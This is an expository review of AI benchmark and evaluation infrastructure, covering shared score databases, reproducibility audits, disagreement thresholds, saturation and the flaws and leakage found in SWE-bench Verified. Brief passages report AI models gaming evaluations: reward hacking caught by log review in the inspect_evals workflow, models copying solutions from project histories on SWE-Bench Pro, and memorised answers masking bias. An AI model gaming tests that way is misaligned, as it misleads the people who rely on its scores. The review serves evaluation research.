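The Wordle puzzles were generally harder than the GPQA questions and varied more in difficulty. Batzner and colleagues suggest that GPQA may soon become too easy to tell strong models apart, while Wordle Arena will continue to provide difficult cases.

Comparisons between benchmarks are less reliable than the results within each one. The formula uses only the difference between ability (θ) and difficulty (b), so adding 1 to every θ and every b doesn't change its predictions. Batzner and colleagues fitted each benchmark separately, so their difficulty estimates are relative to the models that took each test. The Wordle puzzles could look hard partly because weaker models attempted them. Fitting the three benchmarks together would put them on a common scale if enough models had taken all three and the same ability helped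 with each.

### How much money reuse could save

Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning every evaluation in the database would probably cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. They assume 230,000 evaluations of 1,000 questions each, with about 100 input tokens (short pieces of text) and 20 output tokens per question. In two of their three estimates, they add 60% for a second model that grades the answers.

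| Assumption | Cost per evaluation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Very cheap model, no grading model | $0.018 | about $4,000 |
| Mid-priced model with grading | $0.96 | about $221,000 |
| Expensive model with grading | $1.60 | about $368,000 |

They consider the lowest figure unrealistic. Even the highest may be far too low for recent systems, since it leaves out agents and models that reason at length before answering. The 12 agent runs that Batzner and colleagues list for CocoaBench and CORE-Bench Hard cost about $2,440 in total, or roughly $200 each, which is more than 100 times the highest estimate for a single evaluation.

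The database saves less than the cost of repeating every test, because most of the scores were already available in papers and nobody would want to rerun all of them. A developer saves money only if a stored score can replace a test of her own. She often cannot tell whether the settings are close enough, because temperature is filled in for an average of only 23% of rows per format. The saving is probably largest for researchers who need many models' answers to the same questions, because they would otherwise have to run every model themselves.

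### OpenEval and the case for publishing every answer

Researchers often throw away a model's individual answers once they have calculated the total score. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), first released in April, argues that researchers should publish these answers by default, along with the questions, test conditions and scores. The paper's database, OpenEval, has over 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 test items. It organises data by question, while Every Eval Ever organises it by run. According to its website, OpenEval includes several benchmarks that test for failures, such as BBQ for bias and RealToxicityPrompts for toxic output.

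The main argument is that a total score can hide faults in the test. One example is bAbI Task 15, which is meant to measure simple deduction. In a typical question, the model is told that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and must answer what Emily is afraid of. The researchers grouped the questions by which models tended to get them right, and the groups closely matched the correct answers. One group contained all 240 questions with the answer "sheep", and another contained 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf". Most of the "mouse" and "cat" questions were in the remaining group.

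If the test measured only deduction, a model's accuracy should hardly depend on which animal is the correct answer. Some models may prefer certain animals, for example because wolves are commonly feared. A developer who looked only at the total score would mistake this preference for reasoning ability.

Individual answers can also expose bad questions. The researchers calculated each question's discrimination, which is the correlation between models' scores on that question and their scores on the rest of the test. One MMLU question had a discrimination of 0.84, so strong models usually got it right and weak ones usually got it wrong. Others had values near zero or below, which can mean that the question is ambiguous or its answer key is wrong. MMLU-Pro, a later version intended to be harder and cleaner, had a smaller proportion of questions with low discrimination, but many of its questions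 were very easy for recent models.

Such statistics identify questions for a person to inspect, but they do not prove that a question is faulty. Many models are trained on similar data and may make the same mistakes, so results from 70 models are not 70 independent pieces of evidence. A question can also have low discrimination because it measures a real skill that the rest of the test does not cover.

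The most serious objection is that published questions can end up in training data. A model trained on the answers may score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* replies that developers can filter test questions out of their training data more easily if they know what the questions are. Outsiders with access to the answers can also look for signs that a model was trained on them. For sensitive tests, organisers could keep some questions secret, restrict access to registered researchers or delay publication.

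The reply is convincing for benchmarks such as MMLU, whose questions anyone can already download. Publishing models' answers to them adds little risk and makes the test easier to check. The reply is less convincing for a new private test, because its questions can't be made secret again once they are published. Filtering depends on developers choosing to do it, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has yet established how well the proposed safeguards work.

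The organisers of a private test could publish which questions each model got right, under anonymous question numbers, without revealing the questions. This would be enough to apply item response theory and calculate each question's discrimination, but working out why a question gives strange results would still require access to its text. Every Eval Ever and OpenEval both currently require the content of each item, but making that field optional would be a small change.

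## Whether stored scores can be reproduced and compared

Every Eval Ever keeps conflicting scores side by side and leaves readers to work out which ones belong together and why they differ. Evaluation Cards, a website from the same coalition, automates part of this work. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluation Cards* how the site combines the scores in Every Eval Ever with information about the benchmarks and models, then checks each score for missing details and conflicts with other scores. The paper's audit of the combined data is probably the broadest evidence so far on how well people document published scores.

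### Merging names

The same model can appear in the data as gpt-4, gpt-4-0613 and OpenAI GPT-4. Unless software maps these names to one model, nobody can see that two organisations tested it and got different results.

Evaluation Cards therefore keeps a table of known names for models, benchmarks and metrics. When it meets a new name, it goes through these steps and stops at the first match:

1. It looks for exactly the same name in the table.
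2. It ignores capitals, spaces and punctuation, so that "MMLU-Pro" matches "mmlu pro".
3. It removes certain known endings, such as those that mark a compressed copy of a model, and looks again.
4. If nothing matches, it keeps the name as it is and suggests it for human review.

The list of endings is deliberately short, because a longer one might merge different models with similar names.

To test this program, the team checked its results by hand for a random sample of 200 names of each kind. The program was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. None of these percentages gives a whole number out of 200, so the team presumably left some names out. If the three kinds of error were independent, all three names in a score's record would be right only about 66% of the time (0.983 × 0.867 × 0.774). The actual share may well be higher, since the names that occur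 most often are probably the easiest to get right. But the team developed the rules on the same data, so the program could do worse on new names.

If the program merges two different benchmarks, the audit shows a disagreement that does not exist. If it splits one benchmark into two, it hides any real disagreement from the audit and makes each score look as if only one organisation had reported it. The accuracy figures do not separate these two kinds of mistake.

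One of the paper's examples may be a merging error. Hugging Face reported 20.9% for "Llama 3.2" on MMLU-Pro, while a group called Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so these could be the scores of a small model and a much larger one.

### The path to a single score

A claim such as "GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH" leaves out which version of MATH the evaluator used and which part of it. Evaluation Cards gives every score a path with up to five levels. For this claim the path is:

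- **Family:** MATH, a group of related benchmarks
- **Composite:** Artificial Analysis, a collection of 15 benchmarks that the company of that name presents together
- **Benchmark:** MATH-500
- **Split:** advanced mathematics, one part of the benchmark
- **Metric:** accuracy

The claim therefore concerns one part of one version of MATH, as reported by one company. Some benchmarks are not part of a composite, so their scores can be traced in fewer steps.

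The path identifies what the test measured but not how the evaluator ran the model. Reuel and colleagues report that three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500 range from 84.7% (LLM Stats) to 98.9% (Artificial Analysis). The 99.4% in the first example also comes from Artificial Analysis but is above this range. The two Artificial Analysis figures may reflect different GPT-5 settings, or one may cover the whole benchmark and the other a single split, but the paper does not explain the difference.

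Some source records must be split before their scores can be given paths. One HELM record for GPT-4o contains scores on five benchmarks, including 71.3% on MMLU-Pro, and their mean of 63.4%. Evaluation Cards splits it into six results. It groups the MMLU-Pro score with other organisations' MMLU-Pro scores and labels the mean as a summary so that it does not enter later averages. This label makes up for the lack of a flag for averages in the Every Eval Ever format.

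Two decisions about the same record, which covers the 20 November 2024 version of GPT-4o, are harder to judge. Evaluation Cards files the record under GPT-4o and keeps the date as a detail, so organisations that tested different versions can appear to disagree about one model. It also keeps HELM's metric, "COT correct" (the share of right answers when the model reasons step by step), separate from ordinary accuracy. This avoids an unfair comparison, but the software therefore never compares HELM's score with anyone else's accuracy score.

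### The June 2026 audit

On 4 June 2026, Evaluation Cards contained 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. It checks them for four properties, which it calls signals. Each percentage in the table has a different denominator.

| Signal | What the software checks | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the record includes the temperature and maximum output length, plus three more fields for agents | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric | 96.5% lack at least one field |
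| Completeness | How many of 28 descriptive fields are filled in | 635 benchmarks | The median is 10.7% |
| Provenance | Who reported the score, and which risks the benchmark relates to | 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark | 98.2% have one reporting party |
| Comparability | Whether scores differ by more than 5% of the metric's range | Pairs with several parties, or groups of matching scores | 7.2% of pairs, or 51.9% of groups |

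The paper's abstract gives 101,843 results and 10 interviews, but its main text gives 101,955 and 12. The EvalEval Coalition's *Quickstart* lists 632 benchmarks for the same month instead of 635. These differences are too small to affect the findings, but they show why the guide includes a request to cite the date of the data used.

Evaluation Cards is much smaller than its main source, Every Eval Ever, which a month earlier had about twice as many results and more than three times as many models and benchmarks. Neither paper explains the difference. Merging names would reduce the number of models and benchmarks, but not results. Leaving out the scores that alphaXiv collected from papers would reduce all three. However, Batzner and colleagues attribute only about 66,000 runs to other sources, well below the 101,955 results in Evaluation Cards, so this explanation does not quite fit either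 unless the two projects count results differently.

### Missing settings

The maximum output length is missing from 95.6% of the combinations, and the temperature from 93.9%. For 180 model-benchmark pairs, both the developer and an independent evaluator had reported results. On average, the independent evaluators had filled in 16.6% of the basic fields needed for a rerun, while the developers had filled in none.

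The 96.5% figure probably overstates how much information evaluators withheld. The June check required a temperature even for tests that compare the probabilities of fixed answers, where temperature may have no effect. An empty field can also mean that the import program did not copy a public setting. HELM's run files normally include the temperature and output limit, but the HELM record for GPT-4o that Reuel and colleagues print has neither. A better import program could fill some of these gaps, so their argument that the gaps come from the public record and would appear on any platform using the same sources seems too strong.

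The coalition has since changed the check. According to the EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed*, the software now looks for up to eight items and skips those that do not apply:

- the decoding settings, such as temperature
- the reasoning budget
- the output length
- the harness
- the harness version
- how an agent deals with a conversation that has become too long
- the test set
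- the number of attempts

According to the site's front page, the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, 78% of 134,652 combinations now lack at least one applicable item. The earlier figure was 96.5%, but both the rule and the data have changed since then, so the drop does not show that evaluators have become more open.

A smaller audit with a different method also found large gaps. *ReproEvalCard* (Pattnayak and Bhatia, 2026) examined 55 papers from 2022 to 2025 about systems that use language models in several steps. Of these papers, 75% lacked controls on randomness and 61% lacked records of the intermediate steps.

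### Benchmark descriptions written by a language model

The completeness figure depends heavily on a tool called Auto-BenchmarkCards. It collects text from a benchmark's paper, its Hugging Face page and a catalogue of datasets, and uses a language model to turn it into a structured description. Another program checks the description against these sources and flags doubtful statements. The tool also adds related risks from IBM's atlas.

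Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have such a card. Among the 118 benchmarks with a GPT-5 score, the 64 with a card are 93% complete and the rest are 11% complete. The median of 10.7%, or three fields out of 28, therefore mostly reflects that two-thirds of the benchmarks have no card, rather than how well their creators documented them. A benchmark with an excellent paper can still score 11%. If the tool produced about 107 more cards as complete as those for the GPT-5 benchmarks, more than half of the benchmarks would have one and the median would rise to about 93%, even if their creators added no documentation.

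A high completeness score can also mislead. The fact-checking program looks for errors in a card but not for important omissions. MMLU-Pro has 26 of the 28 fields filled in, yet 98% of the 5,079 results on it lack the temperature or output length. Reuel and colleagues warn that developers could present completeness as proof of quality, so the site gives no grades.

### Why the disagreement rate is both 7.2% and 51.9%

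Only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs, about 900, have scores from more than one party. The software marked 7.2% of these, about 65 pairs, as disagreeing because the parties' scores differed by more than a threshold on at least one metric.

But the software can compare two scores only if they have the same split and metric. It found 181 groups of scores from several organisations that met this condition, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores differed by more than the threshold. Even if every group came from a different pair, roughly 700 of the 900 pairs had no comparable scores. The 7.2% figure includes these pairs as if their scores agreed.

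The higher figure is therefore the better estimate of how often comparable scores differ. But it is based on only 181 groups, which probably over-represent well-known models because several organisations are more likely to test those. The coalition now reports a rate of 21% for its larger collection on its front page.

The meaning of "party" is also unclear. In the paper's formula, a party is a type of evaluator, such as the developer or an independent tester, so two independent organisations would count as one party. But its example of a disagreement between parties is the Llama 3.2 case, in which both organisations are independent of Meta. For MMLU-Pro, the text reports six models with such disagreements, while a screenshot of the site shows 82 of 172.

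One of the 82, the open-weight model QwQ-32B, scored 76.4% according to Artificial Analysis, 70.4% on the MMLU-Pro leaderboard and 12.0% on Hugging Face's leaderboard. The lowest score is barely above the 10% expected from guessing among ten options, so that test was probably run or reported incorrectly.

The site's simplified view can hide such conflicts because it shows the median when a benchmark has several results for a model. If the two Llama 3.2 scores were the only ones, the median would be about 41%, which neither organisation measured. The more detailed view lists each score with its source, so it is safer for comparing models.

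Most scores have no other result to compare them with. This matters most for agents, where 15.1% of the pairs have results only from the model's developer, compared with 0.8% for safety benchmarks. The low share for safety is encouraging for a database of failures, but these figures would not include safety tests that a developer ran and never published.

### Rerunning old HELM tests

Even a record that lists every setting might not be reproducible, and the only way to find out is to rerun the test. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 HELM benchmarks on three open-weight models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B. They converted HELM's published results and their own into the Every Eval Ever format and matched the questions by their hashes. They counted two scores as agreeing if they were equal for the same question and metric, even if the model had worded its answers differently.

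This gave 42 combinations of model and benchmark. In 39, the published run and the rerun had questions in common. The other three were all from Entity-Matching, in which a model judges whether two product listings describe the same item. There, each run had 1,000 questions, numbered in the same way, but the two runs had no questions in common.

HELM chooses these questions by picking random positions in a table, using a fixed seed so that it picks the same positions each time. But an update to pandas, a programming library for handling data, changed the order of the rows, so the same positions now held different products. The team confirmed this by running HELM with both versions of pandas. Anyone who had matched the questions by number would have compared answers to different questions without noticing.

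The largest disagreement among the other 39 was for Pythia on SyntheticReasoning-Natural, a test of logical reasoning. Pythia's answers were blank and scored zero in the published results, but in the rerun it gave answers and got some right. Pythia had also produced text in the original run, but each answer began with a line break. HELM was set to stop at the first one, so it deleted the text that followed.

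HELM had recorded a temperature of 0 and a maximum length of 20 tokens for this test, so the result had both fields that the June audit required. But the original run probably used servers run by the company Together, while the rerun used Hugging Face's software on a local machine. Neither the June audit nor the coalition's newer eight-item check covers the provider. The blank answers were easy to spot in Every Eval Ever, but the team had to search HELM's own files and source code to trace them to the provider.

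On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores agreed for each model. Some disagreement was to be expected, because HELM used a temperature of 1 and the model's answers therefore varied at random. If a model has the same probability p of getting each question right, two independent runs agree on a question with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

At p = 0.04, two runs would agree on about 92% of questions, since both usually get the question wrong. So 92% agreement is weaker evidence of reproducibility than it sounds. If some questions are easier than others, agreement will be higher than the formula gives for the average p. The comparison was also uneven because the published files contained one answer per question and the rerun produced five. Batzner and colleagues consider the result consistent with random variation.

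They could not explain the remaining differences. On several other benchmarks, the questions and most answers matched, but some answers had changed, especially Pythia's. The cause could be the software that ran the model, the numerical precision, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) or a different copy of the model, and the surviving records are not enough to tell which. A developer who repeats a published test and gets a slightly different result has therefore not necessarily made a mistake.

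### One loss, two perplexities

Some scores disagree only because two different metrics have the same name. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text, and lower is better. It is roughly the number of equally likely options the model chooses between at each step. Researchers often use it to check how much compression has damaged a model.

To calculate perplexity, a program adds up the model's loss, L, over the whole text. The loss is larger when the model gave a low probability to what actually came next. The program then divides by the length of the text, which it can count in tokens or in words:

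perplexity per token = e^(L / number of tokens)

perplexity per word = e^(L / number of words)

Batzner and colleagues compared two programs on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. A script written for the compression method GPTQ counts tokens, and lm-eval-harness counts words.

| Model | Per token | Per word | Implied tokens per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 | 1.28 |
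| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 | 1.05 |

The last column can be calculated from the other two if both are based on the same total loss, L. For Llama-2-7B, the loss per token is ln 5.47 = 1.699, and the loss per word is ln 8.79 = 2.174. Dividing the loss per word by the loss per token cancels L and gives the number of tokens per word, 2.174 / 1.699 = 1.28.

Batzner and colleagues state that the total loss is identical in both programs. The figure of 1.05 tokens per word for OPT makes this somewhat doubtful, because its tokenizer would have had to keep nearly every word whole, which seems unlikely for articles full of unusual names. The programs may also have prepared the text differently.

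Perplexity per word and perplexity per token are not comparable. Suppose a developer compresses Llama-2-7B and measures a perplexity of 8.90 per word. This is only slightly worse than the original model's 8.79 per word, but the compression would seem to have done severe damage if the developer compared the result with the published per-token figure of 5.47. The choice also affects comparisons between models, since OPT's perplexity is twice Llama's per token but only 1.4 times Llama's per word. Every Eval Ever stores the two kinds under different names, so it can prevent the mistake if contributors record which one they used.

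### Testing the 5% threshold

The threshold for disagreement is absolute, not relative to the scores. Evaluation Cards flags a group if

(highest score − lowest score) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score) > 0.05

For accuracy, which runs from 0% to 100%, the rule flags gaps of more than 5 percentage points, such as between scores of 60% and 66%. If one evaluator finds that a model gives toxic replies 2% of the time and another finds 6%, the rule does not flag the difference, although the second rate is three times the first. The rule is therefore least useful for rare failures, which may be the ones a developer most needs to know about. It also does not suit perplexity, which has no upper limit.

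The rule takes no account of chance, as Reuel and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose two organisations each test a model on their own random set of questions. If their scores are p₁ and p₂ on n₁ and n₂ questions, the standard error of the difference is

unpaired standard error = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

If two scores of about 50% are each based on 200 questions, the standard error of their difference is √(0.25/200 + 0.25/200) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. The 5-point threshold is then only one standard error, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 32% of the time. If five organisations each tested the same model in the same way on 200 questions, their highest and lowest scores would differ by more than 5 points about 86% of the time.

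The threshold is too lenient for large tests. If each organisation uses 10,000 questions, the standard error of the gap is 0.7 points, so a 3-point gap is almost certainly real, but Evaluation Cards would not flag it. A 5-point gap is just significant at the usual 5% cut-off when each organisation uses about 770 questions.

Organisations often use the same questions, and then the unpaired formula usually overstates the role of chance. A hard question is hard in both tests, so much of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out. Let b be the number of questions that the model got right only in the first test, c the number it got right only in the second, and n the total:

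paired standard error = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

Suppose the two tests give different results on 16 of 200 questions, eight in each direction. The standard error of the difference between the scores is √16 / 200 = 0.02, or 2 points instead of 5. If each of the 16 differences were equally likely to go either way, the scores would differ by more than 5 points only about 0.4% of the time. A gap of more than 5 points on the same questions would therefore be good evidence that something about the setup had changed.

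The software could replace the fixed threshold with one based on the standard error, but it would often lack the necessary data. The unpaired formula requires the number of questions, which many Every Eval Ever records omit. The paired formula requires the result for every question. Without this information, nobody can tell how many of the 94 disagreements in the audit came from different test setups and how many from chance.

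## Keeping shared benchmarks correct

The surest way to find out why two stored scores differ is to rerun the benchmark. To do that, an evaluator needs code that still runs, the original questions, and a scoring program that accepts correct answers. Any of these can fail over time, sometimes without an error message.

Benchmark code depends on other people's software. According to Arcadia Impact, the London organisation that managed inspect_evals in 2025, some benchmarks stopped working when Hugging Face's software moved to version 4.0.0. Other updates can change how a benchmark behaves without anyone noticing. Data can also disappear. MLE-Bench, which tests agents on machine-learning competitions, lost a whale-recognition competition because it was no longer available.

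Even the number of tasks can vary between evaluations that use the same benchmark name. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, has 500 tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that the research group runs only 484 of them because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI expects its omissions to change scores very little, but a reader who sees only the benchmark's name would not know about them.

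The inspect_evals project keeps working versions of many benchmarks in one place. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes its first eight months, when it had just over 70 benchmarks. By May 2026 it had more than 120.

### From a published paper to shared code

The maintainers look for new benchmarks in technical reports, a newsletter and suggestions from users. They prefer benchmarks that are well known, come from a credible source and are hard enough to separate the leading models. They also prioritize subjects the collection covers thinly.

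According to its *Technical Contribution Guide*, Inspect Evals may turn down a benchmark that has no published result for any leading model, unless there is a strong strategic need for it. This is sensible because the final check depends on having such a result to compare with, but it makes it harder to add new tests for neglected failures.

In 2025, volunteers did much of the programming in five-week groups of five to ten engineers under one project manager. A benchmark went through these steps:

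1. After a week of training, the volunteer wrote a plan covering the benchmark's scope, method, scoring and how she would verify the result. The manager and another volunteer reviewed it before she started programming.
2. She adapted the original code to Inspect AI and submitted a draft, which the same two people reviewed.
3. Volunteers worked in pairs and ran each other's benchmarks on part of the data.
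4. Automatic tests checked the parts she had written herself, such as the scoring program, and whether the code could still download its data.
5. Someone read the logs to confirm that a leading model or a person could complete the tasks. This catches broken tools, which make a model look worse than it is, and reward hacking, in which a model gets points without doing the task.
6. She ran leading models and compared their scores with the published ones. A difference of more than 5% required an investigation.

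### What the 5% check can miss

Abbas and colleagues report that differences above 5% are fairly common, because authors often leave out settings such as the temperature or the exact API version. The volunteer then has to guess these settings, and may never learn whether the difference comes from her guesses or from a mistake in her code.

A second problem is that volunteers should use the whole dataset where they can, but often run only a random part of it to limit cost, up to $100 or 10 to 20% of the data. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, the published score is 60%, and a volunteer runs 100 of them. If 5% means percentage points, a perfect copy would fail the check by chance about a quarter of the time, and a copy with a bug that lowers the true score by 5 points would pass about half the time. A 2026 Inspect Evals template for AI agents that write these comparisons has since set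 a tighter limit of the full dataset or $5 per model, whichever is cheaper.

Small bugs are even harder to find. If the scoring program mishandles 1% of the questions, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them (0.99¹⁰⁰). Even a full run would probably pass, since the bug could change the score by at most 1 point.

Comparing a score with the published one may be useless for agent benchmarks, which often have few tasks. If a model fails every task in the sample, its score of zero will match a published score near zero whether or not the code works. The maintainers therefore require volunteers to read the logs for obvious, fixable faults.

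Passing the check also proves only that the copy behaves like the original. If the original rejects correct answers, the copy will too.

### How often to ask the same question

Running each question several times reduces the noise from a model's varying answers but costs more. Abbas and colleagues use a rule from Evan Miller of Anthropic to decide when to stop. They pick 100 questions at random, run each one 10 times and calculate two variances:

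- The within-question variance, E[σᵢ²], measures how much the score on one question changes from run to run, averaged over all the questions.
- The between-question variance, Var(x̄), measures how much the questions' average scores differ from each other.

The number of runs per question, K, is large enough when

E[σᵢ²] / K ≪ Var(x̄)

The symbol ≪ means "much smaller than". The reason for the rule is clear from the standard error of the total score on n questions:

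standard error = √( (Var(x̄) + E[σᵢ²]/K) / n )

More runs shrink only the second term. Once it is much smaller than the first, further runs hardly change the result.

Suppose a model always gets 40 of the 100 questions right, always gets 30 wrong, and gets the other 30 right half the time. Each question it gets right half the time has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the others have none, so the within-question variance is 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075. The average score is 0.55. The between-question variance is the average of the questions' squared expected scores minus the square of the average score, which is 0.4 × 1² + 0.3 × 0.5² − 0.55² = 0.1725.

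| Runs per question (K) | E[σᵢ²] / K | Standard error of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.075 | 5.0 points |
| 4 | 0.019 | 4.4 points |
| 10 | 0.0075 | 4.2 points |
| No limit | 0 | 4.2 points |

Four runs seem enough here, since 0.019 is about a ninth of 0.1725. The rule does not define "much smaller", so somebody has to choose the ratio.

Asking new questions reduces the standard error more than repeating old ones. With 400 answers, the evaluator could ask 100 questions four times each, for a standard error of 4.4 points, or 400 similar questions once each, for 2.5 points. Repeating questions is most useful when she has already used every available question.

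The rule is also less suitable for checking a copy against the original on the same questions, because the comparison is then paired and only the run-to-run noise remains. In the example, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 3.9 points, and ten runs of each program reduce it to 1.2. A volunteer who stopped at the K the rule recommends could still mistake noise for a bug.

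### Updates that change the scores

Scores from before and after a correction to a benchmark may not be comparable. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* describes a version label for each task, such as 3-A. The number goes up when a change could affect scores, such as a new prompt, a corrected scoring rule or a different set of questions. The letter changes when people have to run the task differently.

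Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* describes a developer who tests GPT-4o on version 3-A of MLE-Bench, updates the software, and then tests GPT-5 on version 4-B. GPT-5 scores higher, but version 4-B also raised the time limit for each task to six minutes, which may account for some or all of the gain. She can either rerun GPT-4o on the new version or install the old one for GPT-5. Both cost money, and the old version may no longer work.

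Epoch AI had to make this choice in February 2026, when it upgraded the tools and limits in its setup for SWE-bench Verified. Scores rose significantly, so it reran key models and now leaves older results out of its main graph.

In 2025, the maintainers also had to repeat their manual tests whenever someone updated a benchmark. By 2026 they had automated part of this work. Slow tests run every night, and a language model reviews each proposed change before a person does.

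This was not enough to keep the collection growing. Arcadia Impact had asked for 3 full-time staff, but in September 2025 it had the equivalent of 1.2 for more than 90 benchmarks. On 8 May 2026 the project stopped accepting code for new benchmarks. Contributors now keep the code in their own repositories and submit a short file that points to it.

Inspect Evals' *About the Register* gives two reasons for the change. Different benchmarks need conflicting versions of the same software, so updating one could break another, and installing them separately prevents this. The full quality review also discouraged contributors. Most quality checks now inform users without blocking a submission. As a result, a new benchmark can now be listed without anyone having compared its scores with the published ones.

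The older benchmarks remain in the central package, which the nonprofit Generality Labs now maintains. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), only approved contributors can propose changes to the code. Anyone else can report faults and upload the logs that show them.

### Saturation

A benchmark that runs perfectly can still lose its value through saturation, which happens when the best models score so similarly that the benchmark can no longer separate them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied saturation in 60 text-only benchmarks. They took benchmarks from major developers' evaluation reports and highly cited papers, then added types that were missing. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's properties, including its age, size and scores.

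Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = e^(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference. The index is close to 1 if the five scores are within the noise and close to 0 if they are far apart. Akhtar and colleagues call 0.7 or more high and 0.9 or more very high.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. The share rose from 42.9% of benchmarks released in the previous two years to 54.5% of those more than five years old. That trend was not statistically significant by itself, but in a model that included all the properties, age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Requiring free-form answers instead of multiple choice made no meaningful difference.

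The count of 29 depends on an unusual choice. Akhtar and colleagues calculated SE as if a test with n questions had only √n, to stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating. Suppose the best score on a 400-question test is 90% and the fifth best is 88%. With √400 = 20 questions, SE is 9.9 points and the index is 0.96 (very high). With all 400, SE is 2.2 points and the index is 0.44 (moderate). When Akhtar and colleagues tried the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, out of five. The rest must all have moved towards less saturation, since a smaller SE always lowers the index. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92, so the study is better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

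The finding on size is also partly built into the formula, because more questions reduce SE even if the scores stay the same.

A saturated benchmark can still be useful. If models really have mastered the task, similar scores near the top are good news. The index also covers only the five best models, so a toxicity test that all five pass could still reveal toxic output from a small open-weight model that a developer is considering.

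### Leaked answers and faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

A correct benchmark can also lose value when its questions or answers leak into a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified leaked in this way and also had faulty tests, although OpenAI had created it to remove such faults from an earlier benchmark.

Each task in SWE-bench gives the model a real problem report from an open-source project and asks for a change to the code. The change counts as working if it passes the project's own tests, which the model cannot see. OpenAI had three experts check each of 1,699 tasks and published the best 500 in August 2024.

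In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI had examined 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and 59.4% turned out to have serious faults:

- In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One test required a function called get_annotation, a name that the task never mentioned.
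- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the task had not asked for. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI chose tasks that its model found hard, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. This minimum is already above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5 to 10%. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

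OpenAI tested for leakage by having GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google over up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original solution or exact task wording for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identifier. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have revealed them, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for this. The test shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI did not estimate how much this had raised their scores.

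Memorization and faulty tests make each other worse. A model that remembers the name get_annotation can pass a test that an equally capable model without that memory would fail. Memorization could also distort tests for failures such as bias. BBQ's questions and answers are public, so a model that has learned them could look unbiased even if it is biased.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped it because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Epoch AI prevents such copying in its own runs of SWE-bench Verified by deleting each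 project's later history and blocking internet access.

Ganhotra (2026) reports in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that the top score on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of those tasks are broken, the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks are presumably still solvable, and models may have memorised or copied the answers to others.

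Ganhotra criticises OpenAI for publishing its conclusions on both benchmarks but not its verdict on each task. With those verdicts, anyone who had a model's result for every task could remove the broken tasks and recalculate old scores. He proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail covering the review of the tasks, any hidden requirements in the tests, the precautions against leakage, and a second score on any cleaner subset.

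### Ratings that warn users

Most users will never audit a benchmark themselves, so a rating could save them from a bad one. Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024), in *BetterBench*, drew up 46 criteria from published research and interviews with more than 20 people who make or use benchmarks. The criteria cover four stages:

- **Design:** for example, whether the authors define what they are testing and involve experts in the subject
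- **Implementation:** whether the evaluation code works and the data are available
- **Documentation:** whether the authors explain the limitations and report statistical significance
- **Maintenance:** whether someone checks the code and answers users' questions

A benchmark gets 15 points for each criterion it fully meets, 10 for each it partly meets, 5 where its authors only mention the issue and 0 otherwise. An average of 10 counts as reasonably good. At least two of the researchers rated each of 24 benchmarks and agreed on the scores. MMLU came last with 5.5, while the science test GPQA got 11.0. Implementation was the weakest stage, with an average of 6.2. Of the 24 benchmarks, 17 had no easy-to-run script for repeating the original results.

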